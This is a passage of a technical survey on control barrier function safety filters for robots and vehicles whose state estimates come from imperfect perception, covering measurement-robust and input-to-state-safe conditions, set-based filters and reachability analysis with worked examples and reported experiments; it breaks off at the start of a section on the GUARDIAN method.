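The tolerance peaks at about 0.106 near x = 0.55 and is lowest at the edges. A network whose error varies with the state could meet the specification with errors of 0.1 around x = 0.55, as long as it is accurate to within 0.018 at the edges. A uniform bound has to be below 0.018. (An estimate can fall slightly outside the safe set, so strictly the constants must hold there too. On the interval from −1.02 to 1.02 they are a little larger, and the tolerance at the edge is 0.017.)

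The tolerance also depends on α. With α(r) = βr, it is 0.205/(2(3.59 + 2β)) at the edge and β/(2(3.59 + 2β)) at the centre. Lowering β from 1 to 0.205 makes the two equal, at 0.0256. This is the best uniform bound the formula can give with a linear α, 40% better than with β = 1. The improvement doesn't require better perception, but the filter then allows h to fall only about a fifth as fast.

This system can tolerate any perception error. With zero input, dx/dt = x(x² − 1.1025). Inside the safe set, x² − 1.1025 is negative, so the state always moves towards zero, and a controller that always outputs zero keeps the system safe without a camera. Even a controller acting on arbitrarily wrong measurements can't push the state out of the safe set if its inputs are bounded, because the factor 1 − x² removes the input's effect at the edge, where the state moves inward at a rate of 0.1025.

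The formula does not reflect this because it relies on a Lipschitz bound. D(x) is never below 0.205 on the safe set, so zero input satisfies the barrier condition at every safe state. The Lipschitz bound uses only the value of D at the estimate and its steepest slope, 5.59, and allows for D falling that steeply in any direction. At the edge of the safe set, this includes directions that lead outside it, to states the system never reaches. Keeping the error within the tolerance is sufficient for safety, but very far from necessary here.

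### One safe set, two barrier functions

A system that is safe by itself may be an unfair test, because it doesn't need perception. The unstable system dx/dt = x + u from the previous section does. Its state must stay between −1 and 1. No controller can tolerate errors as large as 1, and the linear controller with feedback constant 4 tolerates errors up to 0.75.

With h = 1 − x² and α(r) = βr again, the Lipschitz constants are 4, 2 and 2β, and the tolerance is the larger of |x|/2 and (β − (β + 2)x²)/(4(β + 2)). At the edge, |x| = 1, the tolerance is 0.5 because the input has its strongest effect on h. At the centre, x = 0, the input has no effect on h, and the tolerance is less than 0.25 for every β. The tolerance is lowest in between, where the two terms are equal. This minimum is 0.077 for β = 1 and stays below 0.21 for every β. The uniform bound from the formula is therefore less than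 a third of what a simple linear controller tolerates.

The tolerance of 0.5 at the edge also depends on unlimited input. With β = 1 and inputs of at most 3, it falls to 0.17.

Describing the same safe set with two barrier functions, h₁ = 1 − x and h₂ = 1 + x, removes most of this loss. The effect of the input on each is constant, so no penalty grows with |u|. The two tightened conditions are

−(β + 1)x̂ − β + (β + 1)ε ≤ u ≤ −(β + 1)x̂ + β − (β + 1)ε

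An input between these limits exists exactly when ε ≤ β/(β + 1). The midpoint of the range is u = −(β + 1)x̂, the linear controller of the previous section, which has the same tolerance. This tolerance is 0.75 for β = 3 and approaches 1 as β grows. The low figure of 0.21 came from the choice of h, not from the system or the idea of an MR-CBF.

For a single barrier function whose L_g h is constant and not zero, the first term of the formula is infinite because the filter can always push hard enough away from the edge. With two edges and one input, pushing hard away from one edge pushes towards the other, so the formula for a single barrier function no longer applies. Dean and colleagues derive a separate tolerance for the two-edge case, which they needed for their experiment.

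### The simulated Segway

The experiment simulates a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that balances like an upright broomstick. Both wheels receive the same torque. Two barrier functions limit the tilt, one forward and one backward, and each requires the vehicle to tip more slowly as it nears the maximum.

A virtual camera with a fixed viewpoint records the vehicle 15 times a second, and a model estimates the vehicle's position and tilt from the images. The model uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts values for a new image from its similarity to each training image. The researchers trained it on 800 labelled images covering a grid of positions and tilts, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the labels. They chose the model's settings to minimise the average error on held-out images, although the safety theorem depends on the largest error.

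With this model, a standard barrier filter let the vehicle leave the safe set, while an MR-CBF filter with an assumed error bound of 0.2 kept it inside. The MR-CBF filter also succeeded in the other test, where the standard filter had failed under a constant tilt offset of 0.2.

The camera test shows that the method can work, but the theorem does not fully cover it because the largest error in the MR-CBF run was 0.201, slightly above the bound of 0.2 assumed for the learned model. (The largest error in the standard run, which failed, was 0.183.) The observed errors stayed below the separately computed tolerance, so a filter with a slightly larger assumed bound would still have had suitable inputs.

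The Lipschitz constants are also estimates. The researchers evaluated L_f h, L_g h and α∘h on a grid of states and took the steepest slope between neighbouring points. A slope between two points cannot exceed the true Lipschitz constant, but the function may be steeper somewhere between them. Sampling therefore tends to give constants that are too low, which makes the computed tolerance too high. The scalar example avoided this problem because its constants came from exact derivatives.

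### A real Segway with a stereo camera

A year later, *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reported the first hardware test of an MR-CBF. A modified Segway drove towards a wall of boxes at its top speed of 1 m/s and had to stay behind a line 2 m from the origin. A stereo camera estimated its position, while wheel encoders and an inertial sensor measured its speed and tilt accurately enough that the researchers ignored errors in those measurements.

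The obvious barrier function, 2 minus the position, doesn't work for this vehicle because torque changes the speed but has no immediate effect on the position, so L_g h is zero everywhere. If the Segway reaches the line while moving forward, no input can satisfy the barrier condition. The vehicle must also lean back before it can brake, and to lean back, its wheels must briefly move ahead of its body.

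Cosner and colleagues solved this with a *backup set*, a small set of states around standing upright in which a simple balancing controller is known to keep the vehicle. The onboard computer repeatedly predicts what would happen if this controller took over now. A state counts as safe if the predicted motion stays behind the line for the next second and ends in the backup set. This gives one barrier function for each of a few points along the predicted motion and one for its end, and the filter applies the MR-CBF condition to all of them. Each function depends on the current state through the prediction, so its Lipschitz constants account for how a position error now affects the predicted motion later.

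The researchers set the error bound at 0.4 m after comparing the camera's estimates with motion-capture measurements. The vehicle's computer solved the resulting cone program 250 times a second. In the outdoor run with a standard backup filter, the estimate stayed behind the line but the vehicle crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the measurement-robust filter, both stayed behind it. In simulation, with a constant error of 0.4 m, the standard filter failed after 3 seconds, while the robust filter again kept the vehicle behind the line.

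The experiment shows that the method is fast enough for a real unstable vehicle and handles real camera errors, at least in this simple manoeuvre. As in the earlier simulation, the bounds come from samples. The 0.4 m figure summarises recorded data, and the researchers obtained some of the Lipschitz constants by sampling simulated states and taking the steepest slope. For the outdoor runs, they took the position from the wheel encoders as the true position because it had closely matched motion capture over short distances.

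Backup sets guarantee that a safe input exists when the state is known exactly, but the extra allowance for error can still rule out every torque within the motor's ±20 newton-metres. Cosner and colleagues list this problem and the need for better ways to find the Lipschitz constants as future work. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles input limits by subtracting an error allowance from h at each point of the predicted backup motion, which defines a smaller set for the estimate. As long as the estimate is in this smaller set, the true state is in the original safe set, and the paper proves that at least one safe controller within the input limits exists.

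### Local constants and local error bounds

The tolerance formula uses Lipschitz constants for the whole safe set, so a steep slope anywhere lowers the tolerance at every state. A filter near the centre needs constants only for the states that could have produced its estimate. In the scalar example, using only the states between −0.5 and 0.5 lowers the constant of L_f h from 3.59 to 1.26 and that of α∘h from 2 to 1, which raises the tolerance at the centre from 0.089 to 0.22. The tolerance at the edges stays the same, because the slopes are steepest there. Local constants can therefore make a filter less restrictive in the interior, but they do not raise the uniform error bound that the network must meet.

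The error bound can be local too. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, combines both refinements for a simulated robot in a factory hall. The robot estimates its position from beacons, more accurately when it is near several of them, so the filter's error bound depends on the estimated position. The filter also divides the hall into cells, samples the slopes within each, and uses only those from cells the robot could reach in the next two steps.

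The thesis measures how much wider than the robot a gap has to be before the filter lets the robot through:

| Filter | Extra width, single gap | Extra width, cluttered hall |
|---|---|---|
| One error bound, one set of constants | 0.97 m | 1.08 m |
| Local error bound | 0.45 m | 0.41 m |
| Local error bound and local constants | 0.34 m | 0.34 m |

The full method reduces the extra width by 65.2% and 68.5%, and it was the only method that got the robot to its goal. Most of the reduction comes from the local error bound, which suggests that knowing where perception is accurate matters more than refining the Lipschitz constants, at least in these two simulated halls. The gain depends on good perception. When van Dolderen raised the maximum noise level from 0.10 to 0.15 m, the robot got stuck again.

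Part of the gain comes from weakening the guarantee. When the robot makes little progress near an obstacle, the filter discards the steepest sampled slopes and slows the robot down. The thesis states its worst-case guarantee only for the setting that keeps every slope, and even that setting uses only sampled slopes. The error bound is three standard deviations of the simulated noise, which the thesis treats as covering 99.7% of errors. At 50 independent estimates a second, a bound that fails 0.3% of the time would fail about once every seven seconds. The runs had no collisions, but the worst-case theorem does not guarantee that result.

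*Self-Supervised Online Learning for Safety-Critical Control using Stereo Vision* (2022) estimates the local error while a four-legged robot is operating. An algorithm infers the uncertainty in each visible object's position from the stereo images, and the filter adjusts its allowance for error to match. The standard barrier condition failed to keep the robot safe. A fixed robust condition kept it safe but was overly cautious, while the version with online estimates was safe and less cautious. The estimated uncertainty can replace the bound in the theorem only if the actual error never exceeds it, which is hardest to guarantee in a new environment.

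Another option is to avoid Lipschitz constants where possible. For α(h), Hu uses the lowest value among all states within ε of the estimate instead of a penalty. Rober and colleagues search for the lowest value of the whole sum L_f h + α(h). In the scalar example, the lowest value over the possible safe states is never below 0.205, so zero input passes for any error and the artificial limit of 0.018 disappears. But their filter still evaluates L_g h only at the estimate, so to guarantee safety it must check, after choosing an input, that this input would not do too much harm at another possible state.

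## What happens when the error exceeds the tolerance

An error above the tolerance doesn't have to cause an accident, because the tolerance only marks where a proof stops working. There are three possible outcomes:

- The filter has no valid input, because no command satisfies the tightened condition at the current estimate.
- The system can leave its safe set, but a proof still confines it to a larger set around the original one, called an *inflated safe set*.
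- No guarantee remains.

If engineers give an MR-CBF filter a true error bound that is too large, the onboard optimisation has no solution, which the software can detect. If they enter a smaller bound to avoid this, the filter keeps producing commands, but the safety theorem no longer covers them and the computation gives no sign of this. The relaxed filter of Dean and colleagues also keeps producing commands after its guarantee no longer holds.

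### Why a CBF can exist without an MR-CBF

The unstable system dx/dt = x + u with h = 1 − x² shows how a valid CBF can fail to be an MR-CBF. With α(r) = r, the barrier condition is 1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0. At x = 0 the input drops out of the condition, which becomes 1 ≥ 0 and holds. Everywhere else a strong enough input satisfies the condition, so h is a CBF.

The MR-CBF condition widens that single point into a band of estimates from −ε to ε. Within this band, the penalty on the input is at least as large as its benefit, so the condition can hold only if 1 − 3x̂² is at least 6ε. For ε = 0.2 and x̂ = 0.2, 1 − 3x̂² is 0.88 and 6ε is 1.2, so the filter has no valid input. With this α, h stops being an MR-CBF once ε exceeds 0.155.

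Some inputs are still safe for every possible state at these errors, but they are ruled out because the Lipschitz constants overstate how fast the condition changes. An exact check of every possible state finds a valid input for errors up to 0.577. Beyond that, no single input satisfies the condition at every possible state. For example, if the estimate is 0 and the error can be 0.6, the condition requires u ≤ −0.07 at x = 0.6 and u ≥ 0.07 at x = −0.6. A steeper α raises this limit towards 1, the error that no controller can tolerate.

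### A margin that does not use the error bound

Nanayakkara and colleagues tighten the barrier condition in a different way. Let y = |L_g h(x)|, the strength of the input's effect on h. Their *robust control barrier function* (R-CBF) requires an input that satisfies

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ γ1·y + γ2·y²

where γ1 and γ2 are positive constants chosen by the designer. The added term is zero wherever the input has no effect, and elsewhere a stronger input can make up for it. If the input is unlimited, every CBF is therefore also an R-CBF, and the filter always has a valid input. The error bound does not appear in the condition.

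The proof converts the estimation error into an input error. At the true state x the controller should apply k(x), but it applies k(x̂). If the controller has Lipschitz constant L_k, these inputs differ by at most L_k·ε, which changes the rate of h by at most y·L_k·ε. Together with the R-CBF condition at the true state, this gives

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + γ1·y + γ2·y² − y·L_k·ε

If L_k·ε is at most γ1, the last three terms add up to zero or more for every y, so the ordinary barrier condition holds. The original safe set is therefore forward invariant for all errors up to

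γ1 / L_k

For larger errors the three terms can be negative. Their lowest total is −(L_k·ε − γ1)²/(4γ2), at y = (L_k·ε − γ1)/(2γ2). Now h can fall below zero, but then −α(h) becomes positive and pushes back. With α(h) = βh, the two balance at the edge of the inflated safe set

h(x) ≥ −(L_k·ε − γ1)² / (4βγ2)

So γ1 determines when the guarantee for the original set ends, and γ2 determines how quickly the guaranteed set grows after that.

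For the robot in front of the wall, h is the distance d in metres and y is 1 everywhere. With k = 1 per second, γ1 = 0.3 and γ2 = 0.2, the filter allows speeds up to d̂ − 0.5, the same as the controller with a stopping line 0.5 m before the wall. Its L_k is 1, so the theorem guarantees no contact for errors up to 0.3 m. The actual tolerance is 0.5 m, because the γ2 term also adds to the margin. For an error of 0.8 m, the formula puts the robot at most 0.31 m beyond the wall's surface, and the equations of motion give 0.3 m.

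The R-CBF filter runs without an error bound, but engineers still need one to know whether the original set or an inflated one applies. Its safety guarantee still assumes that the network's error stays below some limit.

A single L_k for all states may not exist either. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that a basic CBF filter is locally Lipschitz if L_g h is never zero, but the local constant can grow from one region to the next. For controllers that are continuous but not necessarily Lipschitz, Nanayakkara and colleagues choose a bounded set around the safe set and prove a result with two error thresholds. The original safe set is guaranteed to stay safe up to the lower threshold, and an inflated set is guaranteed to stay safe up to the higher one. The theorem gives no guarantee above the higher threshold, although they claim in the introduction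 that motion stays bounded at any level of error. L_k is easiest to compute for filters whose command is piecewise linear in the state. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) gives a tight constant for these filters.

### Input-to-state safety

The inflated set comes from earlier work on disturbances. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) uses the example of the system dx/dt = −x + x²u, whose state must stay at or below 2. Zero input keeps it there, but if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the input, a state that starts at 2 grows without bound. Adding the command −x² prevents this, and the state then provably stays at or below 2 + d²/4 for disturbances of size d, or 2.25 for a disturbance of 1. The paper calls a safe set *input-to-state safe* (ISSf) if the system stays in an inflated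 version of it that shrinks to the original as the disturbance goes to zero.

An ISSf-CBF has only the quadratic term, so γ1 is zero and the formula gives an inflated set for every error above zero. A filter with only the linear term protects the original set for errors up to a threshold but has no guarantee above it. The R-CBF uses both terms.

A system with only the weaker ISSf guarantee may still stay in its safe set. In the example with the command −x² and a disturbance of 1, a state at 2 moves inward at a rate of 14. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023) show how to prove more in such cases in *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*. They use a lower bound on the gradient of h to find a level h\* for which the set h ≥ h\* is forward invariant. If h\* is negative, this set is an inflated version of the original safe set. If h\* is zero or positive, the original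 set remains safe, and a positive h\* also measures how much of it the controller leaves unused.

### Why larger coefficients stop raising the guarantee

Without input limits, a designer can make γ1 and γ2 as large as desired. But raising them can make L_k grow faster than γ1, because a filter with large coefficients changes its command sharply when the estimate changes slightly.

The system dx/dt = x + u shows the effect. The filter below applies the smallest input that satisfies the R-CBF condition with h = 1 − x², α(r) = r and γ2 = 0.1. The last column gives the largest error for which the state actually stays between −1 and 1, calculated from the equations of motion.

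| γ1 | L_k | Guaranteed tolerance γ1/L_k | Actual tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.052 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.109 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 9.2 | 0.163 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 55 | 0.091 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 205 | 0.049 | 0.95 |

The guaranteed tolerance peaks near γ1 = 1.5 and then falls, while the actual tolerance keeps rising. The proof assumes that the steepest change in the command can occur at any state and is always in the harmful direction. In this example, the steepest change occurs well inside the safe set, where the filter starts to act. The inflated set is just as pessimistic. With γ1 = 1.5 and an error of 0.3, the formula allows the state to reach 2.2, but the state stays within 1.

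High sensitivity still causes practical problems. With γ1 = 10, an error of 0.01 can change the command by about 2, so a noisy estimate would make the actuator jerk back and forth.

Actuator limits restrict the coefficients directly. If the input cannot exceed U in size, the R-CBF condition has a solution at a state only if

γ1 + γ2·y ≤ U + D(x)/y

where D(x) = L_f h(x) + α(h(x)) as before. At the edge of the safe set in the example, y is 2 and D is −2. With U = 3 and γ2 = 0.1, γ1 can therefore be at most 1.8.

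In *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026) derive the corresponding exact limit for the quadratic term when inputs are confined to any closed, bounded and convex set. In their example, the input must stay within ±15, but the most cautious setting they try would add a correction of about 55 at the edge of the safe set. They also point out that no choice of coefficient helps if the actuator is too weak to satisfy even the ordinary barrier condition.

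Nanayakkara and colleagues recommend starting with small coefficients and raising them until the filter is robust enough, becomes too sensitive, or reaches the input limits.

### Simulations with misleading estimates

In the first simulation, a wheeled robot must stay within 1 m of a corridor's centre line while following a wavy path that leaves the corridor. The state estimate understates the size of each component by at most δ, so the robot appears safer than it is.

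A plain CBF filter let the robot violate the safety condition at δ = 0.1. An ISSf-CBF with γ2 = 1 reduced the violation but did not prevent it at δ = 0.1 or above. R-CBF filters kept the robot in the original safe set for δ up to a threshold that depended on the coefficients, but with γ1 = γ2 = 2 and δ = 0.1, the robot stayed close to the centre line and did not follow the path. The thresholds come from the simulated runs, not from γ1/L_k, so the experiment doesn't test how close the theoretical limit is to the real one.

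The second simulation models a Segway that starts tilted at −0.5 radians. With an error of δ = 0.2, again chosen to make the state look safer than it was, a plain CBF filter let the vehicle leave its safe set, while an R-CBF filter with γ1 = γ2 = 1 kept it inside. With only the quadratic term, the vehicle left the original set even at small errors.

The third simulation compares the R-CBF with the MR-CBF on the scalar system from the previous section, which is safe under zero input. This time the state starts outside the safe set, at x = 1.3, where the system drifts away unless the controller acts. Above a certain constant error, the state grew without bound under the MR-CBF filter but stayed bounded under the R-CBF filter (γ1 = γ2 = 0.2). This is an advantage of the R-CBF, because an unexpectedly large error can push a system out of its safe set. The result is consistent with the MR-CBF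 theorem, which only covers systems that start inside the set.

### Adjusting the coefficients during operation

Fixed coefficients must suit the worst error the robot will meet, so they make it too cautious the rest of the time. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues describe a filter that chooses new values of γ1 and γ2 at every control step. It samples states within the current error bound, calculates how much the command would change at each, and searches for the coefficients that minimize the inflation of the safe set. Unlike the original R-CBF filter, it needs an error bound while it runs.

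They tested the filter on a tracked robot that had to pass two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. The robot estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors, and the estimation software supplied a 95% confidence interval, which the filter used as its error bound. Without any robustness terms, the robot fell off the platform. With fixed coefficients, it stayed safe but deviated from its reference path for 35.8 seconds, compared with 16.6 seconds for the adaptive version. The researchers also tried coefficients that depended only on the value of h, a method from *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021). That method worked in simulation but violated the safety condition on the real robot, because the coefficients did not respond when the position estimate became less certain.

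The adaptive filter's theorem requires a bound that the error never exceeds, but the error can fall outside a 95% interval. The sampling can also miss the worst change in the command, and it holds γ1 and γ2 fixed while comparing commands, whereas the real filter would choose new coefficients at a different estimate. The hardware results are encouraging, but the theorem's full guarantee does not apply to them.

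### Staying where a safe input exists

A filter can also run out of valid inputs partway through a run. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, demonstrated this with the system

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂ + u

which must stay outside an oval region around the origin. Each coordinate of the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.5, which is too much for an MR-CBF to exist. They used the method of *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026), which finds an input that is valid for all possible states whenever there is one. From several starting points, the system still drifted into a region where no such input existed.

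The difficulty arises where the sign of L_g h is uncertain, because the filter cannot determine which input direction increases h. If L_g h has the same sign throughout the safe set, a strong enough input in one direction is valid for every possible state, however large the error. The *recursive CBF* framework therefore adds a second barrier function, h₂ = L_g h − 0.1, which keeps L_g h at 0.1 or above. In this example, a strong positive input increases both h and h₂, so the two conditions never conflict. A mirror-image version keeps L_g h negative. In simulations with random errors of up to 0.5, the system avoided both the oval and the region without valid inputs.

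The framework assumes that the true state always lies in a known, bounded set, which can be any size. It also assumes a single, unbounded input. With a lower limit of 0.1 on L_g h, the filter may need an input ten times as large as the shortfall in the barrier condition. The controller also needs the initial sign of L_g h.

Not every safe set allows this. A system avoiding an obstacle can commit to one side of it, but a system confined to an interval has to push left near one end and right near the other. For dx/dt = x + u with h = 1 − x², the framework's conditions necessarily fail because no controller can keep that system safe with errors of 1 or more.

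### Making the inflated set meet the safety goal

An inflated set is useful only if all the states in it are acceptable. With an error of 0.8 m, the robot's inflated set includes positions up to 0.31 m beyond the surface of the wall, so the robot can stay in the set and still hit the wall. Kolathaya and Ames make a similar point about large disturbances, for which the inflated set reaches far into the unsafe region. The guarantee is more useful when h = 0 marks a soft limit, such as a comfortable following distance.

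If h = 0 marks real danger, engineers can design the filter for a smaller set. They choose a buffer m, use h − m as the barrier function, and make m at least as large as the expected inflation:

m ≥ (L_k·ε − γ1)² / (4βγ2)

When the error exceeds the tolerance, the designer can shrink the safe set until its inflated version lies inside the original. The new barrier function can change the filter's sensitivity, so the designer has to recompute L_k and check the inequality again. For the robot with an error of 0.8 m, the buffer is 0.3125 m, which moves the stopping line from 0.5 to 0.8125 m. The robot then stops at least 1 cm from the wall. The direct calculation in the first section would put the line at 0.8 m, so the general formula adds only 1.25 cm.

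Choosing the buffer requires an error bound, which the R-CBF filter itself did not need, and guessing too low or too high causes problems. Alan and colleagues simulated a pendulum pushed by an unknown force. A filter that assumed half the real force limit let the pendulum leave its safe set, while one that assumed twice the limit confined it to a small part of the set.

Agrawal and Panagou (2022), in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, shrink the set for the estimate instead. If h has Lipschitz constant L_h and the error is at most M(t) at time t, the true state is safe whenever

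h(x̂) ≥ L_h·M(t)

The controller only has to keep the estimate in this smaller set. The buffer can shrink during operation as the estimate becomes more accurate. This method requires a known equation for how the estimate changes over time. An observer, which updates its estimate from a model and new measurements, has such an equation, but a network that computes a fresh estimate from each image does not. Engineers can use the network's output as a measurement for an observer if they can bound the output's error.

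The set can shrink only so far, because it must still contain states in which the system can do its job, and some controller must be able to keep the system inside it.

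## Controllers that check every state the estimate could stand for

MR-CBFs and R-CBFs check the barrier condition only at the estimate and tighten it with an extra term, which can be far larger than needed or too small. A filter can instead look for an input that is safe at every state that could have produced the estimate. Rober and colleagues call the first approach point-based and the second set-based.

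### One input for every possible state

Let X be the set of possible states, such as all states within ε of the estimate. With D(s) = L_f h(s) + α(h(s)) as before, a set-based filter requires an input u for which

D(s) + L_g h(s)u ≥ 0 for every s in X

An input that passes this test satisfies the barrier condition at the true state, wherever in X that state lies. For a given h, the test adds no extra margin, because it rejects an input only if that input violates the condition at some state the system could be in. The test is still demanding, since a single input has to satisfy the condition at every state in X.

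*A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* illustrates the difference with the scalar system dx/dt = x(x − 1.05)(x + 1.05) + (1 − x²)u, for which the MR-CBF tolerance was so pessimistic. The estimate is 1, and the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05. With α(r) = r, the terms at three of the possible states are:

| Possible state | D | L_g h | D + L_g h·u for u = 2 |
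|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.46 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 1.05 | −0.10 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Any input from about 0.48 to 2.47, including 2, is safe at every possible state. An MR-CBF filter has no valid input here, because at the estimate the input has no effect on h and the allowance for error is larger than D.

A filter that takes the worst D and the worst L_g h separately also finds no acceptable input. For a positive input, it combines D = −0.10 with L_g h = −0.19, although these values belong to different states. In the states where L_g h is negative, D is large enough to offset the input's effect, and in the states where D is negative, L_g h is positive, so the input helps. Both terms depend on the same unknown state, so the exact requirement evaluates them together.

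Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that X can often be smaller. If the system started in the safe set and the filter has kept it there, the true state must be in that set, so the filter only has to check the possible states that are safe. In the example, these are the states from 0.95 to 1, where zero input is enough, as it is at every safe state of this system. The advantage of also checking the possible states outside the safe set is that the condition then drives the system back if something unexpected has pushed it out.

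### From infinitely many conditions to one

The set X usually contains infinitely many states, so a computer can't check them one by one. The duality method first maps each state s in X to the point with coordinates L_g h(s) and D(s). For a fixed input, the condition is linear in these coordinates. If it holds at two points, it also holds everywhere on the line segment between them, because a weighted average of two non-negative numbers is never negative. The filter can therefore work with the convex hull, the smallest convex shape around all the points, without ruling out any valid input.

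When the hull is a polygon, finding its worst point for a given input is a linear program. Duality lets the filter avoid solving this program again for every input it considers. The program has a dual problem, and every feasible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the program's minimum. If any of these bounds is zero or above, the input is safe. The filter searches for the input and the dual solution together, in one quadratic program. It can handle an ellipsoid similarly, with a harder but still convex program.

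The hull also shows whether a safe input exists. If the input is unlimited, a safe input exists whenever the hull contains no point with L_g h = 0 and D ≤ 0. In the example, the hull crosses L_g h = 0 where D is about 0.2, so a safe input exists.

Most hulls are neither polygons nor ellipsoids, so the filter encloses the points in one of these shapes, which makes it slightly more conservative. In a simulation of a point mass whose position and speed could each be wrong by up to δ, the researchers used a polygon with sides in 16 directions. They ran each filter from ten starting states. With the standard filter, the point mass left the safe set at every positive δ, and the MR-CBF filter had no valid input for δ above 0.1. With the duality filter, the point mass stayed safe at every δ tested. For a simulated Segway, they drew 1,000 possible states at each step and fitted an ellipsoid around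 the resulting points. The vehicle stayed safe, but a point between the samples could lie outside the ellipsoid, so this version only approximates the proved method.

### An obstacle straight ahead

Suppose a small robot drives towards an obstacle 1 m wide. It moves forward at a fixed 1 m/s and can move sideways at up to 0.5 m/s. To get past, it must be at least 0.5 m to the left or right of the obstacle's centre when it arrives. A robot known to be exactly in line with the centre needs one second to move that far, so it must start moving sideways at least 1 m before the obstacle.

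Now suppose the estimate places the robot in line with the obstacle's centre, with an error of up to 0.2 m. To be sure of passing on the left, the robot must move 0.7 m sideways, since it may really be 0.2 m to the right of centre. This takes 1.4 seconds, so it must commit to a side at least 1.4 m before the obstacle. If it waits until 1.2 m, it can move only 0.6 m sideways. There is still a safe direction from each possible position, but no command is safe for all of them, because going left fails if the robot is 0.2 m to the right and going right fails if it is 0.2 m to the left. Later images may not help, because with a constant error the estimates can be the same whichever position the robot is really in.

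At a distance of d metres, with an estimated sideways offset of ŷ from the centre, the tolerance is

ε ≤ 0.5d − 0.5 + |ŷ|

At 1.2 m this gives a tolerance of 0.1 m if the estimate is on the centre line and 0.4 m if it is 0.3 m to one side. The second tolerance is larger because one direction is safe for every position the robot could be in.

A barrier condition can become impossible to satisfy earlier than this calculation suggests, because it only limits how fast h can fall now. A robot slightly to the right of centre has to move closer to the centre line before it can pass on the left. This can lower h faster than the condition allows, even when the robot has plenty of time to complete the manoeuvre.

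Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, observed the problem in simulations of a car that drives at constant speed towards an obstacle and estimates its position from a beacon. One filter they tested applies a barrier condition to the estimate and its uncertainty together. It had no valid input in 13% of time steps, when the car was heading for the obstacle's centre and steering had no immediate effect on the condition. With this filter, the car collided in 1.2% of 2,000 runs. Their own filter, which looks ahead and accounts for how the uncertainty will grow as the car moves away from the beacon, had no collisions. Its guarantee is probabilistic and applies to each instant separately.

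The shape of the set also matters. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must pass through one of two doors in a wall, at heights of 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. It receives a single height reading, which is wrong by exactly +1 or −1. If the reading is 1.5, the true height is 0.5 or 2.5. Both lead through a door, so moving straight ahead is safe. A filter that uses only an error bound of 1 has to allow for every height from 0.5 to 2.5, including those blocked by the wall between the doors, and cannot prove that any command is safe for all of them.

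The robot in this example also needs memory. After the reading, its sensors provide no more information about its height, so it has to store that reading and update it each time it moves. A filter that builds X from the latest image alone may therefore check many states that earlier images had ruled out.

### Verifying a fixed controller for a taxiing aircraft

Reachability analysis calculates which states can lead to failure over a period of time, so it can account for manoeuvres that a barrier condition would reject. Researchers have applied it to a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera, a task that Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe in detail. A Cessna 208B rolls down a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. Software crops each image, converts it to grey and shrinks it to 8 × 16 pixels,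 so the network receives only 128 numbers. From these it estimates the distance p from the centre line in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. The steering angle, also in degrees, is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft that is 5 m off the centre line but points straight ahead therefore steers 3.7 degrees towards the line.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns each state a value V, the smallest safety margin the system will ever have from that state under the worst-case disturbances. The system stays safe if it starts in a state where V is positive. A computer calculates V backwards in time on a grid of states. At each step, V is the lower of the current margin and the worst value one step later.

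When the controller is already fixed, perception error can be treated as one more disturbance in this calculation. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal did this for the steering law above, over 20 seconds of taxiing from the centre line, with the edges of the safe set 10 m to either side. They measured the network's errors on simulated test images and chose error limits that covered a given share of them. The aircraft was provably safe with limits that covered up to 99.68% of the test errors. The proof does not apply to a run in which an error exceeds the limits.

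With limits that covered 99.7%, the original steering law failed, but it passed with some other values of its two constants. Some values made things worse. If the law reacts too strongly to p, a wrong position estimate makes the aircraft overcorrect and leave the runway. If it reacts too strongly to θ, a wrong heading estimate can make the controller steer as if the aircraft were aligned while it drifts off the runway.

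A second case study compares the reachability calculation with random testing on a simulated rover, whose position error grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction when it drives in the dark. The researchers simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each state on the grid. The runs missed many unsafe states that the calculation had found, because few random error sequences come close to the worst one. The calculation also determines how long the rover can drive before it must switch on its headlights, which reset the error to zero.

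Reachability can also be less pessimistic than tools that enclose the possible states in simple shapes at every step. In a simplified rover test with a position error of up to 0.5 m in each direction, one such tool, NNV 2.0, classified 1.9 to 3.2 times as large a region as unsafe as reachability did. The excess accumulates because each new shape must also account for the parts of the previous shape that contained no possible states.

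### GUARDIAN

Standard reachability is harder to use for choosing an input, because it assumes that the controller can react to the true state. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, calculate V under this assumption beforehand and deal with the uncertainty while the system is running. Their filter defends against an attacker who changes the camera image slightly, with a known limit on the change to each pixel. It repeats four steps:

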